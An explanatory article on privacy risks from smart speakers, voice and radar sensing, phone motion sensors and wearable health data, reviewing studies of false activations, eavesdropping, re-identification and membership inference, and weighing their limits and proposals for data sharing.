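A smart speaker analyses sound all the time, but it should send audio to its maker only after it detects a wake word such as "Alexa". Schönherr, Golla and colleagues reverse-engineered the software of a first-generation Amazon Echo to find out how it detects the word (*Unacceptable, where is my privacy?*, 2020). A small neural network scores each sound from 0 to 1 by how closely it resembles the wake word, and a score above 0.57 counts as a match. Between 0.1 and 0.57, the Echo records a near miss, uploads nothing and leaves its light off. The threshold drops to 0.43 while the Echo plays music or handles a call, so a word on television that scores 0.5 could start a recording then but not at other times.

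After a match, the light comes on and the Echo streams audio to Amazon, starting about half a second before the supposed wake word. A more powerful model in the cloud then checks the match. If it finds no wake word, it signals the Echo to stop, but by then the Echo has uploaded at least one or two seconds of speech. If the cloud model also mistakes the sound for the wake word, the upload can easily last ten seconds or more.

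Schönherr and colleagues tested 11 speakers from eight manufacturers and found that the indicator light reliably showed when audio was being uploaded on all but one. The exception, a Xiaomi speaker, seemed to upload sounds that nearly matched its wake word without lighting up. The Echo was running software from 2019, so its thresholds may have changed since.

### How often speakers record by mistake

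Anything that sounds enough like the wake word can make a smart speaker record people who never spoke to it. In *When Speakers Are All Ears*, Dubois, Kolcun and colleagues (2020) played 134 hours of dialogue from 12 television shows to a set of smart speakers, twice in the United States and twice in Britain. The speakers activated by mistake up to 0.95 times an hour. Most activations were short, but on some devices one in ten lasted at least ten seconds, long enough to catch part of a private conversation. Many were also unpredictable, because the same dialogue didn't always trigger the same speaker again.

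Evidence from a lawsuit over Alexa recordings suggests a much lower rate in ordinary homes. A March 2026 ruling, the US District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Order Granting in Part Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), cites an average of one to three false activations per device per month. It also gives the figures behind such an estimate. An Alexa device decides about 2.4 million times a month whether it has heard its wake word, and about one decision in a million is a false activation:

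2,400,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 2.4 false activations a month.

At 0.95 an hour, the highest rate that Dubois and colleagues measured, a speaker that heard four hours of television a day would activate by mistake about 114 times a month. The average rate was lower, and most homes don't play continuous dialogue next to the speaker. Detection may also have improved since 2020, and Amazon may count false activations differently. The court adds that the rate depends heavily on the household, since someone called Alexa or a family with a Lexus could set off the device every day.

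Even at the lower rate of two false activations a month each, three speakers would make 72 unintended recordings a year. Amazon declined to describe false activations publicly as "very rare" because most people will eventually experience one.

The problem persists partly because a misheard phrase can produce a sensible transcript. *Not All Speech Is Intent* (Saraswat, Neelagiri and Yadav, 2026) describes a second check, developed at Samsung, that runs after the assistant transcribes the speech and before it answers. An AI model judges whether the user meant to speak to the device, and an added layer corrects that judgment using patterns from earlier mistakes. The layer learns from reactions such as the user saying "stop" or ignoring the answer.

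The researchers tested the check on 3,667 interactions with a commercial assistant, of which 1,309 were unintentional. They selected these interactions, so the proportion doesn't show how often speakers activate by mistake. The threshold in the table is the confidence the model must reach before it blocks a request. The last column covers genuine requests made in difficult conditions, such as background noise.

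| System and threshold | Unintended activations stopped | Genuine requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone, 0.85 | 55.3% | 21.0% |
| With the added layer, 0.85 | 43.2% | 6.8% |
| Model alone, 0.90 | 25.4% | 10.9% |
| With the added layer, 0.90 | 40.7% | 6.5% |

At the 0.90 threshold, the layer is better on both counts, but the assistant still answers 59% of the unintended activations. The real improvement may be smaller, because the test included some interactions the layer had learned from. The bigger privacy problem is that the check runs after the device has captured and transcribed the conversation, so it can stop the assistant from answering but not from recording.

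### Assistants that don't wait for a wake word

Developers also want people to be able to talk to an assistant without repeating its name. *Training Intelligent Voice Assistant Wakeup with Controllable Synthetic Conversations* (Sowański and Leszczyński, 2026) presents a system that needs the wake word only once. It classifies each later remark as a command or part of another conversation, so it has to analyse remarks that aren't addressed to it.

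Such a system would make far more mistakes than a wake-word detector unless it were extremely accurate. *Selective Attention System (SAS)* (2026), which describes a filter for this purpose, estimates that a smart speaker in a home hears about 100 stretches of speech an hour during the day, and that about eight are meant for it. Suppose the filter wrongly accepts only 1% of the other 92. Over twelve hours a day, that makes

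92 × 0.01 × 12 × 30 ≈ 331 mistakes a month,

more than a hundred times the Alexa figure. A filter that runs entirely on the device could limit the harm by deleting whatever it rejects, but the 331 remarks it wrongly accepts would still go on to the assistant.

AI pendants and wristbands go further by processing whole conversations. In 2025, for example, Bee's wristband and Limitless's pendant listened throughout the day and turned the wearer's conversations into transcripts, summaries and reminders, with much of the processing done in the cloud. Amazon bought Bee that year, and Meta bought Limitless. Recording other people is part of these devices' purpose, so false activations are no longer the main issue. Bee said it did not keep the audio, which protects the sound of a bystander's voice, but the transcripts can still include what they said.

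Camera glasses work more like a smart speaker, since the wearer usually decides when to record. Meta's Ray-Ban glasses turn on a small light on the frame while they take a photo or video. The light helps only if people nearby notice it and know what it means, and they can't learn from it what an AI model will later infer from the picture. A light is even less useful on a pendant that listens all day, because if it is always on, visitors can't tell from it when a conversation has become part of a permanent record.

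### What a voice reveals besides words

A voice recording can reveal more than the words spoken. Men's vocal folds are on average longer than women's and vibrate more slowly, so pitch is a good guide to an adult's sex. Age, emotion and illness are harder to infer. An angry person may speak louder and faster, and Parkinson's disease often makes speech quiet and monotonous. A model can learn such patterns from labelled recordings, but each has several possible causes. A quiet, flat voice might be a sign of Parkinson's, depression or tiredness, or the speaker may be trying not to disturb someone.

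Identity is the inference most developed in products. Voice assistants offer profiles that distinguish members of a household, for instance to play each person's own music. Schönherr and colleagues point out that a similar voice or a recording can fool these profiles, so they are a convenience, not a security feature. The profiles can still link a request to a particular person. A US court has allowed Illinois residents to sue Amazon as a group over alleged voiceprints, according to Bloomberg Law's *Alexa Users Win Class Status in Amazon Biometric Privacy Suit* (2025).

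Other inferences can enter products for ordinary reasons. Samsung's check uses a speaker's pitch and speaking rate to decide whether they meant to talk to the assistant, and it treats hesitation as a possible sign of a mistake. Saraswat and colleagues designed the check to store only general patterns on the device, without audio or transcripts. But a company that measures hesitation to avoid wrong answers could use the same measurement to judge whether a customer is unsure about a purchase.

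Microphones also pick up sounds that people don't intend to make. *Breath as a biomarker* (Wakili, Asaju and Jung, 2025) reviews methods for monitoring breathing. One estimates breathing rate from breath sounds, with an average error of 1.7 breaths a minute, rising to 3.8 when people ran at 12 km/h. Another scored 93% at detecting chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a common lung disease, from lung sounds. Doctors normally record these sounds at the chest, so the result doesn't show that a smart speaker across the room could detect the disease.

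### Sonar from a smart speaker

A smart speaker can also measure the heartbeat of someone who is silent. In 2021, Wang, Nguyen and colleagues used one to time heartbeats from the echoes of inaudible tones. They tested 26 healthy people and 24 hospital patients with heart conditions, each sitting about half a metre from the speaker. The median error in the time between heartbeats, compared with an electrocardiogram, was 28 milliseconds for the healthy group and 30 for the patients.

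At 60 beats a minute, heartbeats are 1,000 milliseconds apart, so an error of 28 milliseconds is less than 3%. That is precise enough to reveal some medical problems. In atrial fibrillation, a common disorder of the heart's rhythm, the time between beats can vary by hundreds of milliseconds. The individual intervals would show this irregularity, even though the patient's average heart rate might look normal.

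The participants sat close to the speaker and kept still, which made measurement much easier than it would be in a living room. The experiment shows that a speaker could check the heartbeat of someone who sits down in front of it, but not that a speaker on a shelf could monitor the heartbeats of everyone in the room.

Products use inaudible sound for simpler tasks. Several Amazon Echo speakers can use it to detect whether anyone is in the room, for example to turn on the lights, and Google has used it in Nest displays to detect when someone comes closer. These tasks need less precision than measuring a heartbeat because a walking person changes the echo much more. But the devices use the same basic parts as the heart experiment, a loudspeaker and several microphones, and a manufacturer could add new inferences through a software update. A switch that actually disconnects the microphones stops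 sonar as well as listening, because the device can no longer receive the echo.

### Speech without a microphone

When a phone plays a caller's voice, the earpiece also shakes the phone's body very slightly. Radar can measure this movement in the same way as a breath, but the signal is far weaker. Basak, Padarthi and Gowda (2024), in *mmWave-Whisper*, put the vibration at about 7 micrometres, or 0.007 mm. Their radar had a wavelength of about 3.8 mm, so the earlier formula gives

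phase change = 360° × 0.014 mm ÷ 3.8 mm ≈ 1.3°.

The heartbeat in the earlier example shifted the phase by about 43 degrees. The radar also has to take thousands of readings a second to follow speech, but only a few a second to follow breathing.

Basak and colleagues converted the phase into a crude recording and gave it to Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model, which they had adapted with simulated and real radar recordings. The adapted model recognised 44.7% of words from a phone 25 to 125 cm away. This was the first radar experiment to transcribe full sentences with a large vocabulary from a phone's earpiece. Earlier ones had recognised digits, keywords or a fixed set of sentences. The system recovered only what the person on the other end of the call said, because the earpiece doesn't play the voice of the person holding the phone.

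The mistakes can be hard to spot because a speech recognition model fills gaps with likely words, so a poor signal can still produce a fluent sentence. In one case, "his constancy to her was now rewarded" became "her consciousness of her was now in order". The researchers argue that even partial transcripts are dangerous, since lip readers follow conversations while identifying only 30 to 40% of words. That holds for someone who knows the context, but an eavesdropper who doesn't may be unable to tell which words are right.

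Later experiments did better under some conditions. In *Wireless-Tap* (2025), Basak and Gowda returned to earpieces, using several phone models. In *We Can Hear You with mmWave Radar!* (2025), Han, Huang and colleagues tried to recover speech played by a loudspeaker, as in an online meeting. Their radar measured a light reflective film half a metre from the loudspeaker.

| Experiment | What vibrated | Distance from radar | Word accuracy |
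|---|---|---|---|
| Basak and colleagues | Phone | 25–125 cm | 44.7% |
| Basak and Gowda | Phone | 50 cm | 59.3% |
| Basak and Gowda | Phone | 3 m | 2% |
| Han and colleagues | Film near a loudspeaker | 1.5 m | About 66% |

Basak and Gowda say their system for eavesdropping on phone calls has a range of three metres, but at that distance it recognises only one word in 50. An eavesdropper would have to be close enough to hear the person holding the phone anyway.

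The 66% in the last row comes from new sentences by people whose voices were already in the training data. Han and colleagues also tested the system on seven unfamiliar speakers. The sound quality fell only slightly, but they don't give a word accuracy for those speakers. Sound quality stayed steady up to three metres and was slightly worse at 4.5. It fell noticeably when the loudspeaker was quiet or the radar was at a wide angle. The barriers they tested were glass, acrylic and cardboard, though they describe the system as working through walls. Glass clearly reduced the quality.

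Speech is harder to recover from live conversation than from a loudspeaker. In *Who Speaks What from Afar*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) placed a radar outside a soundproof room with a double-glazed window and measured the vibrations of objects on a table. A voice shakes nearby objects more than distant ones, so each seat at the table produces its own pattern. When three volunteers spoke in turn, software with no prior samples of their voices attributed 99% of the speech to the right person. When loudspeakers replaced the people, it was more than 90% accurate at up to 2.8 metres.

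The software told speakers apart by where they sat, not by their voices, so two people who swapped seats would probably confuse it. In a separate test of recovering words, it identified 85% of spoken digits played by a loudspeaker, compared with 10% for guessing, but ten digits are a very small vocabulary. The experiment therefore shows that an outsider could learn who spoke when in a meeting, which can be sensitive in itself, but does not show that they could learn what was said.

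A public competition produced more modest results for recovering speech through glass with radar. In the *ICASSP 2026 Radar Acoustic Speech Enhancement (RASE) Challenge* (Tan, Reju and colleagues, 2026), teams tried to restore speech that a radar had measured from a loudspeaker or from foil beside it. The organisers kept the test recordings secret and took them from a different collection than the training data. The best team scored 0.26 on a measure of intelligibility that runs from 0 to 1. This score shows how much performance depends on the conditions, but it isn't an upper limit, because the rules banned outside data and pretrained models, which a real eavesdropper could use.

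Better software can't fully make up for what the radar fails to measure. Han and colleagues note that consonants such as k, p, s and t depend on frequencies around 2 kHz, while the phone recordings in the 2024 experiment contained little above 1.5 kHz. Measuring a person's throat has a different drawback, because the mouth and tongue haven't yet shaped the vibrations there into words. *RadarVox* (2026) concludes that radar is more useful for aiding a microphone than for replacing one.

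### The motion sensor inside the phone

A phone can also pick up vibrations from its own loudspeaker, because its motion sensors sit in the same case. Android, Google's phone software, therefore limits ordinary apps to 200 motion readings a second. A sensor can directly represent frequencies only up to half the rate at which it takes readings, so

200 readings a second ÷ 2 = 100 Hz,

which is below the pitch of most adult voices. At 1,000 readings a second, the limit rises to 500 Hz. That still excludes much of what makes speech intelligible, but higher frequencies leave distorted traces in the lower ones, and a model can learn to use them.

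*Your Camera Can Hear You* (Ji, Wang and Zhang, 2026) reports a gap in this protection. Phone cameras use a motion sensor to correct for shaky hands, and many phones pass its readings to any app using the camera. Of 50 Android phones released between 2020 and 2026, 26 gave apps more than 200 readings a second this way, and six recent models gave 800 to 1,000. The app needed permission to use the camera but not the microphone. Android's privacy switches, which are supposed to cut off the camera and microphone for every app, didn't stop the readings.

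On those six phones, the researchers' model recognised 52.1% of words on average. They trained it entirely on simulated vibrations, so an attacker would not need recordings from the victim's phone or even from another phone of the same type. Earlier attacks did much worse on unfamiliar phones because of the same domain shift that limits Wi-Fi sensing. Simulating many different phone bodies and sensor rates seems to have removed much of this problem.

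When Ji and colleagues reduced the readings to between 400 and 499 a second, accuracy fell to 32.4%, and at Android's usual limit of 200 it was 2.3%. The flaw is therefore relatively easy to fix, and the researchers have reported it to the manufacturers. The attack works only while an app is using the camera, and only on speech from the phone's own loudspeaker, such as the other person on a video call.

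### Would an eavesdropper bother?

Radar's main advantage over a hidden microphone, which is cheap and records every word, is that nobody has to enter the room. In the attack that Han and colleagues describe, however, someone has already placed a suitable material inside, and an intruder who can do that could leave a microphone instead. Radar might still appeal to a spy who fears a search for hidden electronics. Ordinary objects such as snack bags also contain similar film, so a suitable material may already be in the room. These risks are remote for most people.

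The motion-sensor attack would be easier to use against ordinary people, because millions already carry the hardware and the attacker doesn't have to get within three metres of anyone. The attacker would still have to persuade the victim to install an app and let it use the camera. Ji and colleagues demonstrated the attack on test phones and do not report that any real app has used it.

Smart speakers and AI pendants record clear speech directly through a microphone, and their owners chose to use them. A visitor is therefore much more likely to end up in an accidental Alexa recording or a friend's automatic transcript than in a radar measurement taken through the window.

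## What wearable data reveal and how people are re-identified

A watch can record its wearer day and night for years, usually under an account in the wearer's name, though outsiders can't easily eavesdrop on it. AI models can now estimate health conditions from these records after training on fairly few labelled examples. Researchers and companies also share the records without names, but in several experiments software identified the wearer from the signal.

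### Learning by filling in gaps

A watch maker may hold years of customer data without knowing which customers have high blood pressure. Foundation models need fewer labels for such conditions because they learn from unlabelled data first. *LSM-2* (Xu, Narayanswamy and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google model that learned from 40 million hours of data from 60,440 people, who had consented to the use of their data in research.

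The model works on one day at a time. Five sensors measure pulse, movement, skin conductance, altitude and temperature, and software condenses their readings into 26 values a minute, or 37,440 a day. During training, an algorithm cuts each of the 26 signals into ten-minute pieces and hides either 80% of the pieces at random, every signal in half of the ten-minute periods, or half of the signals for the whole day. The model then estimates the hidden values from the visible ones.

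Suppose the algorithm hides someone's heart rate from 14:00 to 14:10. The visible data show that the person was climbing a hill, with a pulse of 90 just before the gap and 120 just after it. If the model estimates 105 beats a minute and the true average was 110, the squared error is 5², or 25. The algorithm adjusts the model's weights to reduce the average squared error over all the hidden values. To estimate those values well, the model has to learn how the signals are normally related, such as how quickly a pulse settles after exercise.

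Real records already have gaps because people charge their watches or wear them loosely. None of the 1.6 million daily records in the dataset was complete, and the average day lacked 49% of its values. Google's earlier model filled these gaps with guesses. LSM-2 ignores the gaps, so it can use the incomplete records that ordinary customers produce.

After this training, the model can turn a day's data into a vector, here a list of 384 numbers that summarises the day. Predicting a condition then takes only a simple formula:

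score = weight 1 × number 1 + weight 2 × number 2 + …

The researchers choose the weights using people whose condition they know. With just two numbers, 0.5 and −0.2, and weights of 2 and 1, the score is 2 × 0.5 + 1 × (−0.2) = 0.8. A higher score means the person is more likely to have the condition.

### What the models can predict

Xu and colleagues had health labels for 1,250 people and about 100,000 labelled examples of 20 activities, such as running, golf and dancing. The table compares LSM-2 with an ordinary neural network trained only on the labelled data. For hypertension and anxiety, it shows how often the model scores a random person with the condition above a random person without it, the same measure used for the antidepressant detector.

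| Prediction | LSM-2 | Network trained only on labels |
|---|---|---|
| Hypertension | 75% | 62% |
| Anxiety | 76% | 71% |
| Which of 20 activities | 47% correct | 72% correct |
| Age | 6.5 years off on average | 7.4 years off |
| Body mass index | 4.4 points off on average | 5.1 points off |

Learning from unlabelled data helped identify health conditions, for which labels were scarce, but the ordinary network was much better at recognising activities, for which it had plenty of labelled examples. The researchers learned who had hypertension or anxiety from a questionnaire. Many organisations could persuade a thousand people to fill one in, though few could collect medical diagnoses from 100,000.

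A score of 75% is far too weak for a diagnosis, and Xu and colleagues say nobody should use the results as one. That score could still be good enough for a company sorting a million customers into likely and unlikely buyers of a blood-pressure monitor.

Switching off one sensor may not prevent the inference. When the researchers removed all data derived from the pulse sensor, LSM-2's F1 score for hypertension fell only from 0.65 to 0.61. Removing the night's data lowered the scores for hypertension and anxiety by about 5%, while removing a morning, afternoon or evening made almost no difference. This suggests that sleep is especially revealing, although the "night" lasted 12 hours and the other periods only four each.

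Apple's behaviour model, also from 2025, uses summaries such as step counts and walking speed instead of raw sensor signals. Apple trained it on 2.5 billion hours of data from about 162,000 people and tested it on 57 health-related predictions. Combined with a model of the pulse signal, it scored about 92% for detecting pregnancy, on the same scale as the 75% for hypertension. Someone might want to keep a pregnancy from an employer or a relative for a while.

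SleepFM, a Stanford model published in 2026, was trained on about 585,000 hours of sleep-laboratory recordings from some 65,000 people. From a single night, it predicted 130 conditions with a score of at least 0.75, meaning that at least 75% of the time it assigned the higher risk to whichever of two people developed the condition first. For dementia, the figure was 85%. But sleep laboratories record brain waves, muscle activity and the heart's electrical signal, so these results don't show what a watch could predict.

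Wearable models are also growing quickly. *Towards a General Intelligence and Interface for Wearable Health Data* (Narayanswamy, 2026) presents a model trained on more than a trillion minutes of data from five million people, or about 139 days each. The model was tested on 35 prediction tasks covering heart disease, metabolism, sleep, mental health, lifestyle choices and demographic facts. Its accuracy improved as the model and the amount of data grew together.

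Smaller models can also infer sensitive information. *OpenMHC* (Schuetz, Bai and colleagues, 2026) compared wearable foundation models with older methods on health predictions and other tasks. The foundation models did well, but carefully tuned older methods, such as one that combines many small decision trees, remained highly competitive. A small company with well-labeled data could therefore make some of the same inferences as Google or Apple.

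### Linking a vector to a name

Vectors can also help to identify people. In a linkage attack, someone has a nameless record, perhaps from a medical study, and a named one, perhaps from a company fitness programme. A model turns a stretch of signal from each into a vector, much like WhoFi's signatures, and the software measures the distance between them:

distance = √[(a₁ − b₁)² + (a₂ − b₂)² + …]

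Suppose an employee's vector is (3, 5). One nameless record has the vector (3.3, 5.4), at a distance of √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5. Another has the vector (6, 1), at a distance of √(9 + 16) = 5. The software links the employee to the nearer record, and the attacker can then read any diagnosis or drug use listed in it. In an open set, the software also needs a maximum distance for a match.

A model can make people re-identifiable even if it wasn't built to recognise them. *Quantifying privacy risks in foundation model representations of brain MRI* (2026) tested models that had learned from brain scans for other purposes. On one of its two datasets, more than 89% of patients were re-identified from the vectors produced by even the least risky model. That percentage doesn't apply to watches, because brain anatomy is much more stable than a person's daily movements.

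Still, the result suggests that vectors may not be anonymous. For example, the model in *Cardiovascular-Kidney-Metabolic Health Age Using Wearables and Blood Biomarkers* (2026) condenses many days of a participant's Fitbit-style data into a single vector, which is a list of numbers. Nobody could read a heart rate from it, but software might be able to match it to another vector from the same person.

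### Activity totals and personal details

Some records are easy to link because of the details that accompany the signal. In *Feasibility of Reidentifying Individuals in Large National Physical Activity Data Sets* (2018), Na, Yang and colleagues used data from 14,451 Americans who had worn a motion sensor on the hip for a week. They added up each person's movement over 20-minute intervals, trained software on the data from Monday to Wednesday, and tested whether it could match the data from Thursday and Friday to the right person.

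The imagined attacker is an employer with a wellness programme. It knows its employees' names, activity and personal details (age, sex, education, household income, ethnicity and country of birth), and it obtains nameless health records that include activity data. The table shows the best results for the 4,720 adults and 2,427 children in the 2003–2004 survey.

| What the software used | Adults identified | Children identified |
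|---|---|---|
| Personal details only | 81% | 62% |
| 20-minute activity totals only | 6% | 11% |
| Both | 95% | 87% |
| Personal details and daily activity totals | 87% | 70% |

The often-quoted 95% re-identification rate therefore depends mostly on personal details. Activity data alone identified only 6% of adults, though that is about 280 times better than guessing. When the researchers kept only age and sex alongside the activity data, the rate for adults fell to 32%. Removing income, education and origin would have protected far more people than replacing 20-minute activity totals with daily ones.

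In the main test, everyone in the Thursday and Friday data was also in the earlier data. In a further test, a quarter of the people to be matched were not in the earlier data, and the software could return "no match". It gave the correct result for 90.5% of adults, counting correct rejections. Na and colleagues expect accuracy to fall substantially if the two sets have fewer people in common. The personal details also matched perfectly because they came from the same interview, whereas an employer's record of someone's education or household income may be missing or out of date.

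### One day of wrist movement

Raw movement data are much more distinctive than activity totals. *WristPrint* (Saleheen, Ullah and colleagues, 2021) studied 353 employees who wore a wrist sensor in everyday life for ten weeks. The sensor took 25 readings a second, enough to capture how someone swings an arm or turns a wrist.

The attacker in this experiment trains a neural network on a database without names, then gives it movement data from a person whose name they know. The network divides the data into 20-second pieces and calculates the probability that each person in the database produced each piece. The software then averages each person's probabilities across all the pieces. If person A gets 0.5, 0.3 and 0.7 for three pieces, their average is 0.5. If person B gets 0.2, 0.6 and 0.1, their average is 0.3. The software chooses A if 0.5 is above the threshold for a match.

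The set was open. The database contained 226 of the participants, and the researchers left 71 others out of training altogether. Accuracy when people were walking was high:

| Length of named sample | People in the database correctly matched | Strangers wrongly matched |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 90.3% | 2.2% |
| 30 minutes | 94.1% | 3.5% |
| 60 minutes | 94.0% | 1.75% |

In a separate dataset of 25 people, the error rate for strangers stayed low, at about 1% for an hour of data. This is much stronger evidence than a closed-set test provides.

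WristPrint is better known for the finding that a full day of data carries a re-identification risk of 96%. This is easy to misunderstand, because Saleheen and colleagues define risk as a weighted average:

risk = share in database × correct matches + share not in database × correct rejections

With an hour of walking and 226 of 353 people in the database, that gives 0.64 × 94% + 0.36 × 98.25% ≈ 95.5%. The measure counts a correctly rejected stranger as a success. If only 1% of the people tested were in the database, the formula would give a higher "risk" of about 98%, though the attack would identify hardly anyone. For someone in the database, the 94% is more informative.

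Saleheen and colleagues also calculated the full-day figure by adding up separate activities. An average participant wore the sensor for ten hours, including half an hour of walking and six minutes of exercise. The researchers estimated that the exercise reveals as much as 40 minutes of walking, eight hours of keeping still as much as 30 minutes, and other movement as much as 50 minutes. With the half hour of actual walking, the day is equivalent to 40 + 30 + 50 + 30 = 150 minutes of walking. This estimate is reasonable, but it assumes that evidence from different activities can simply be added together. Someone who never exercises would also reveal less.

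The network may have recognised some of the sensors as well as the people, because each participant's data came from one device. Accelerometers have tiny calibration errors, and an earlier method that Saleheen and colleagues cite used these errors to recognise 53% of devices. As future work, the researchers suggest a test with a different watch for the named sample, which would show whether this happened.

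### Recognising a heartbeat

*Does deidentification of data from wearable devices give us a false sense of security?* (Chikwetu, Miao and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 72 experiments that identified people from body-worn or similar sensors. Of the 57 that reported how often the software named the right person, 53 had a rate between 86 and 100%. In the experiments that gave a recording length, the recordings lasted between one second and five minutes.

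All but four of the 72 experiments behind these figures had fewer than 100 participants. The researchers always had a complete list of participants, so the experiments don't show that anyone could name a person without one. Most experiments recorded people in one session or in sessions close together, as the BFId Wi-Fi experiment did. One exception identified five firefighters almost perfectly from single heartbeats recorded up to six months later. Another identified 33 people over six weeks with 96% accuracy, using ten heartbeats each.

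Both of these used the electrocardiogram (ECG), which records the heart's electrical activity. The shape of an ECG depends partly on the heart's anatomy and on how the electrical signal travels through it. Hospitals record ECGs routinely, and many smartwatches can take a short one when the wearer touches the watch with the other hand.

*Linkage Attacks Expose Identity Risks in Public ECG Data Sharing* (Wang, Khatibi and colleagues, 2025) tests open-set identification, in which the attacker holds ECG samples from only some of the people in the data. The software has to match new samples to those people and reject samples from everyone else. The study combines five public datasets, several of them made up of heart patients. It reports data from 109 people, although the datasets it lists add up to 106.

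The published accuracy of 85% is close to the 86% the team reports for an attacker with full access to the target dataset, a scenario it calls unrealistic. For an attacker who doesn't know who is in the dataset, the best accuracy was 74%. Adding artificial noise to the recordings left accuracy at 72%, so light noise would be a poor defence.

Even the 74% may be too high for a real attack, because the attacker's samples came from the same datasets as the targets. For 47 of the people, the original recordings last only half an hour, so the software may have compared heartbeats recorded by the same electrodes minutes apart. A real attacker might instead have a ten-year-old ECG from another clinic.

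The attack also makes many more mistakes with strangers than WristPrint does. Suppose an employer has named samples from 1,000 employees, ten of whom took part in a medical study, and searches the study's nameless data for all 1,000.

| | WristPrint, 60 minutes of walking | ECG attack |
|---|---|---|
| Strangers wrongly matched | 1.75% | 15.6% |
| False matches among 990 employees | About 17 | About 154 |
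| Correct matches among ten participants | About 9 | At most 9 |
| Share of matches that are wrong | About 65% | About 95% |

The employer could rule out false matches using other information, such as an age that doesn't fit. An employer who doesn't check could wrongly attribute another person's heart disease to an employee who never took part in the study.

### Was this person in the training data?

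A model can also leak information about the people in its training data. Membership inference tests whether a particular person's data was used to train the model. If a hospital trained a model only on patients with heart failure, evidence that someone was in the training data would suggest that they have heart failure.

One version of the attack uses the gap-filling task. A model may fill in hidden stretches more accurately for people whose data it was trained on. Suppose its average error is 0.8 on ECGs from people in the training data and 1.1 on ECGs from other people. If its error on the ECG being tested is 0.75, the attacker guesses that the person was in the training data. In other versions, the attacker checks whether the model's vector for that person is unusually close to those of known participants.

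*Membership Inference Attacks Expose Participation Privacy in ECG Foundation Encoders* (Wang, Chakrabarty and colleagues, 2026) tested both approaches on four kinds of model and five datasets. The tests used up to 2,000 ten-second ECG segments per person, with the threshold set so that about 1% of outsiders would trigger a false alarm. On two small datasets, the attack on the vectors detected every participant when the model had learned by comparing altered copies of the same signal. At best, the vector attack detected 35% of participants in a dataset of heart-rhythm recordings and 28% in the largest dataset. Models that had learned by filling in gaps often leaked less through their vectors than through their errors.

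The perfect scores come from tests on very few people. Every detection rate that Wang and colleagues report for the vector attack on the two small datasets is a multiple of one seventh, which suggests that they tested only seven participants from each. If they tested about as many outsiders, one false alarm would make the false-alarm rate about 14%, so the experiment can't confirm a rate of 1%.

The outsiders also came from different datasets than the participants. The original equipment took between 128 and 1,000 readings a second, and converting everything to 250 may have left traces that the models could detect. The attack may therefore have recognised the equipment or the hospital instead of the person. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that revealing which institution someone's data came from is also a privacy problem. That is true, but it is a different problem from a model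 memorising individual patients' data.

An attacker would need an ECG of the target and access to the model's output. The attack on the vectors also requires recordings from some people the attacker already knows are participants. Even a successful attack on a model trained on five million watch wearers would reveal little more than that the target owned such a watch. The danger is greatest for models trained on small groups with a particular illness. For these models, differential privacy, which adds noise to limit what a model reveals about any one person, may be worth using despite its drawbacks.

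### Who already holds a named sample?

All of these attacks require information about a known person, usually a second sample of the same signal. *Open Data Sharing in Clinical Research and Participants Privacy* (Hallaj, Heinke and colleagues, 2025) therefore distinguishes re-identification from "pseudo-reidentification", in which software finds a pattern unique to one person but can't tell who that person is. A dataset can pass a legal test of anonymity and still contain such patterns. Hallaj and colleagues think outsiders are very unlikely to link these patterns to names, because normally only the original research team has the participants' identities.

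This is a good reply when the person searching is a stranger. Someone who downloads a research dataset out of curiosity has no wrist recordings of their neighbours to match against it. A suspicious partner might get a sample from a shared phone, but would learn more by opening the health app than by searching a dataset that may not include the other person.

The reply is weaker for organisations that collect named data as part of their business, such as watch makers, which hold names and body signals for millions of people. But Xu and colleagues say that data at this scale isn't stored in raw form, which is why LSM-2 uses one set of values per minute. WristPrint needs 25 readings a second, so it doesn't show that a company could match its existing records to a research dataset, though a company that started keeping raw data could try.

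Employers and insurers may receive activity totals through wellness programmes. Judging by Na and colleagues' results, those totals alone would identify few people. But an employer also knows each employee's age, sex and salary, and could often find the right record from such details without any sensor data.

Hospitals hold named ECGs but can usually look up the patient's diagnosis already. Re-identifying a patient in research data would tell them something new only if the patient had told researchers something, such as drug use, that they had not told the doctor. App developers might also be able to re-identify people, since Android lets ordinary apps take up to 200 motion readings a second, eight times the rate WristPrint used. But a phone in a pocket moves differently from a wrist, so a model trained on wrist data might not recognise the phone's owner.

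The experiments don't show how well records held by two different organisations could be linked, because Na, Saleheen and Wang and their colleagues all took both samples of a person from the same data collection. A real attacker would have to match data from different devices and different years, perhaps after the person had been injured or changed jobs. As with Wi-Fi, such changes could lower accuracy a great deal. None of these researchers reports a case in which someone used the method against real people.

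People in a wearable dataset may be re-identified years after its release. A research team can't take back data that thousands of people have downloaded, and an attacker may later obtain a named sample to match against it, for instance when a participant joins an insurer's fitness scheme or a company suffers a data breach. Saleheen and colleagues give the example of an insurer that learns about a customer's past smoking or pain from a study the customer once joined to help science. Old data should become harder to match as people's movement patterns change with age and illness, but none of these experiments measured how quickly.

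### Proposals for sharing research data

Sharing data lets other scientists check results and study questions the original team never considered. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), a major funder of medical research, has since 2023 required the researchers it funds to submit data-sharing plans. Nebeker, Samiei and Kumar (2026), in *Sharing digital health data responsibly*, point out that the NIH policy allows restrictions for privacy reasons but doesn't explain how to judge the risk from detailed sensor data. Their argument relies heavily on the 96% figure from WristPrint, which Kumar also worked on.

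They make five proposals. Funders should say how far researchers must aggregate such data before release, or require controlled access where aggregation would make the data useless. Researchers should match their protections to the type of sensor, the number of readings a second, the length of the recording and the intensity of the activity. Consent forms should explain the risk of re-identification clearly. Anyone who receives the data should sign an enforceable agreement not to identify participants. Institutions and funders should punish those who break it.

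Of the proposals, aggregation has the most direct experimental support. In Na and colleagues' experiment, 20-minute totals alone identified only 6% of adults, and daily totals alone 0.2%. But aggregation would give little protection if researchers published detailed personal information alongside the totals. It also removes the fine detail about movement that scientists need to study problems such as tremor.

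Controlled access keeps the detail in the data but limits who can see it. Applicants usually explain their project to a committee, and the strictest systems let them analyse the data only on a secure computer, without taking a copy. Hallaj and colleagues warn that such checks cause delays and can exclude people who don't work for a recognised institution. *A multimodal dataset of real world mobility activities in Parkinson's disease* places its wrist movement data under controlled access because of the proven risk of re-identification, but publishes group-level information and some of the labels openly.

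*OpenMHC*, by Schuetz and colleagues, also compromises by offering a large wearable dataset to qualified researchers and publishing the weights of trained models. Checks on who can use the data won't prevent membership inference if the published models reveal who took part. Nebeker and colleagues' proposals concentrate on shared data, so a complete policy would also need to cover models.

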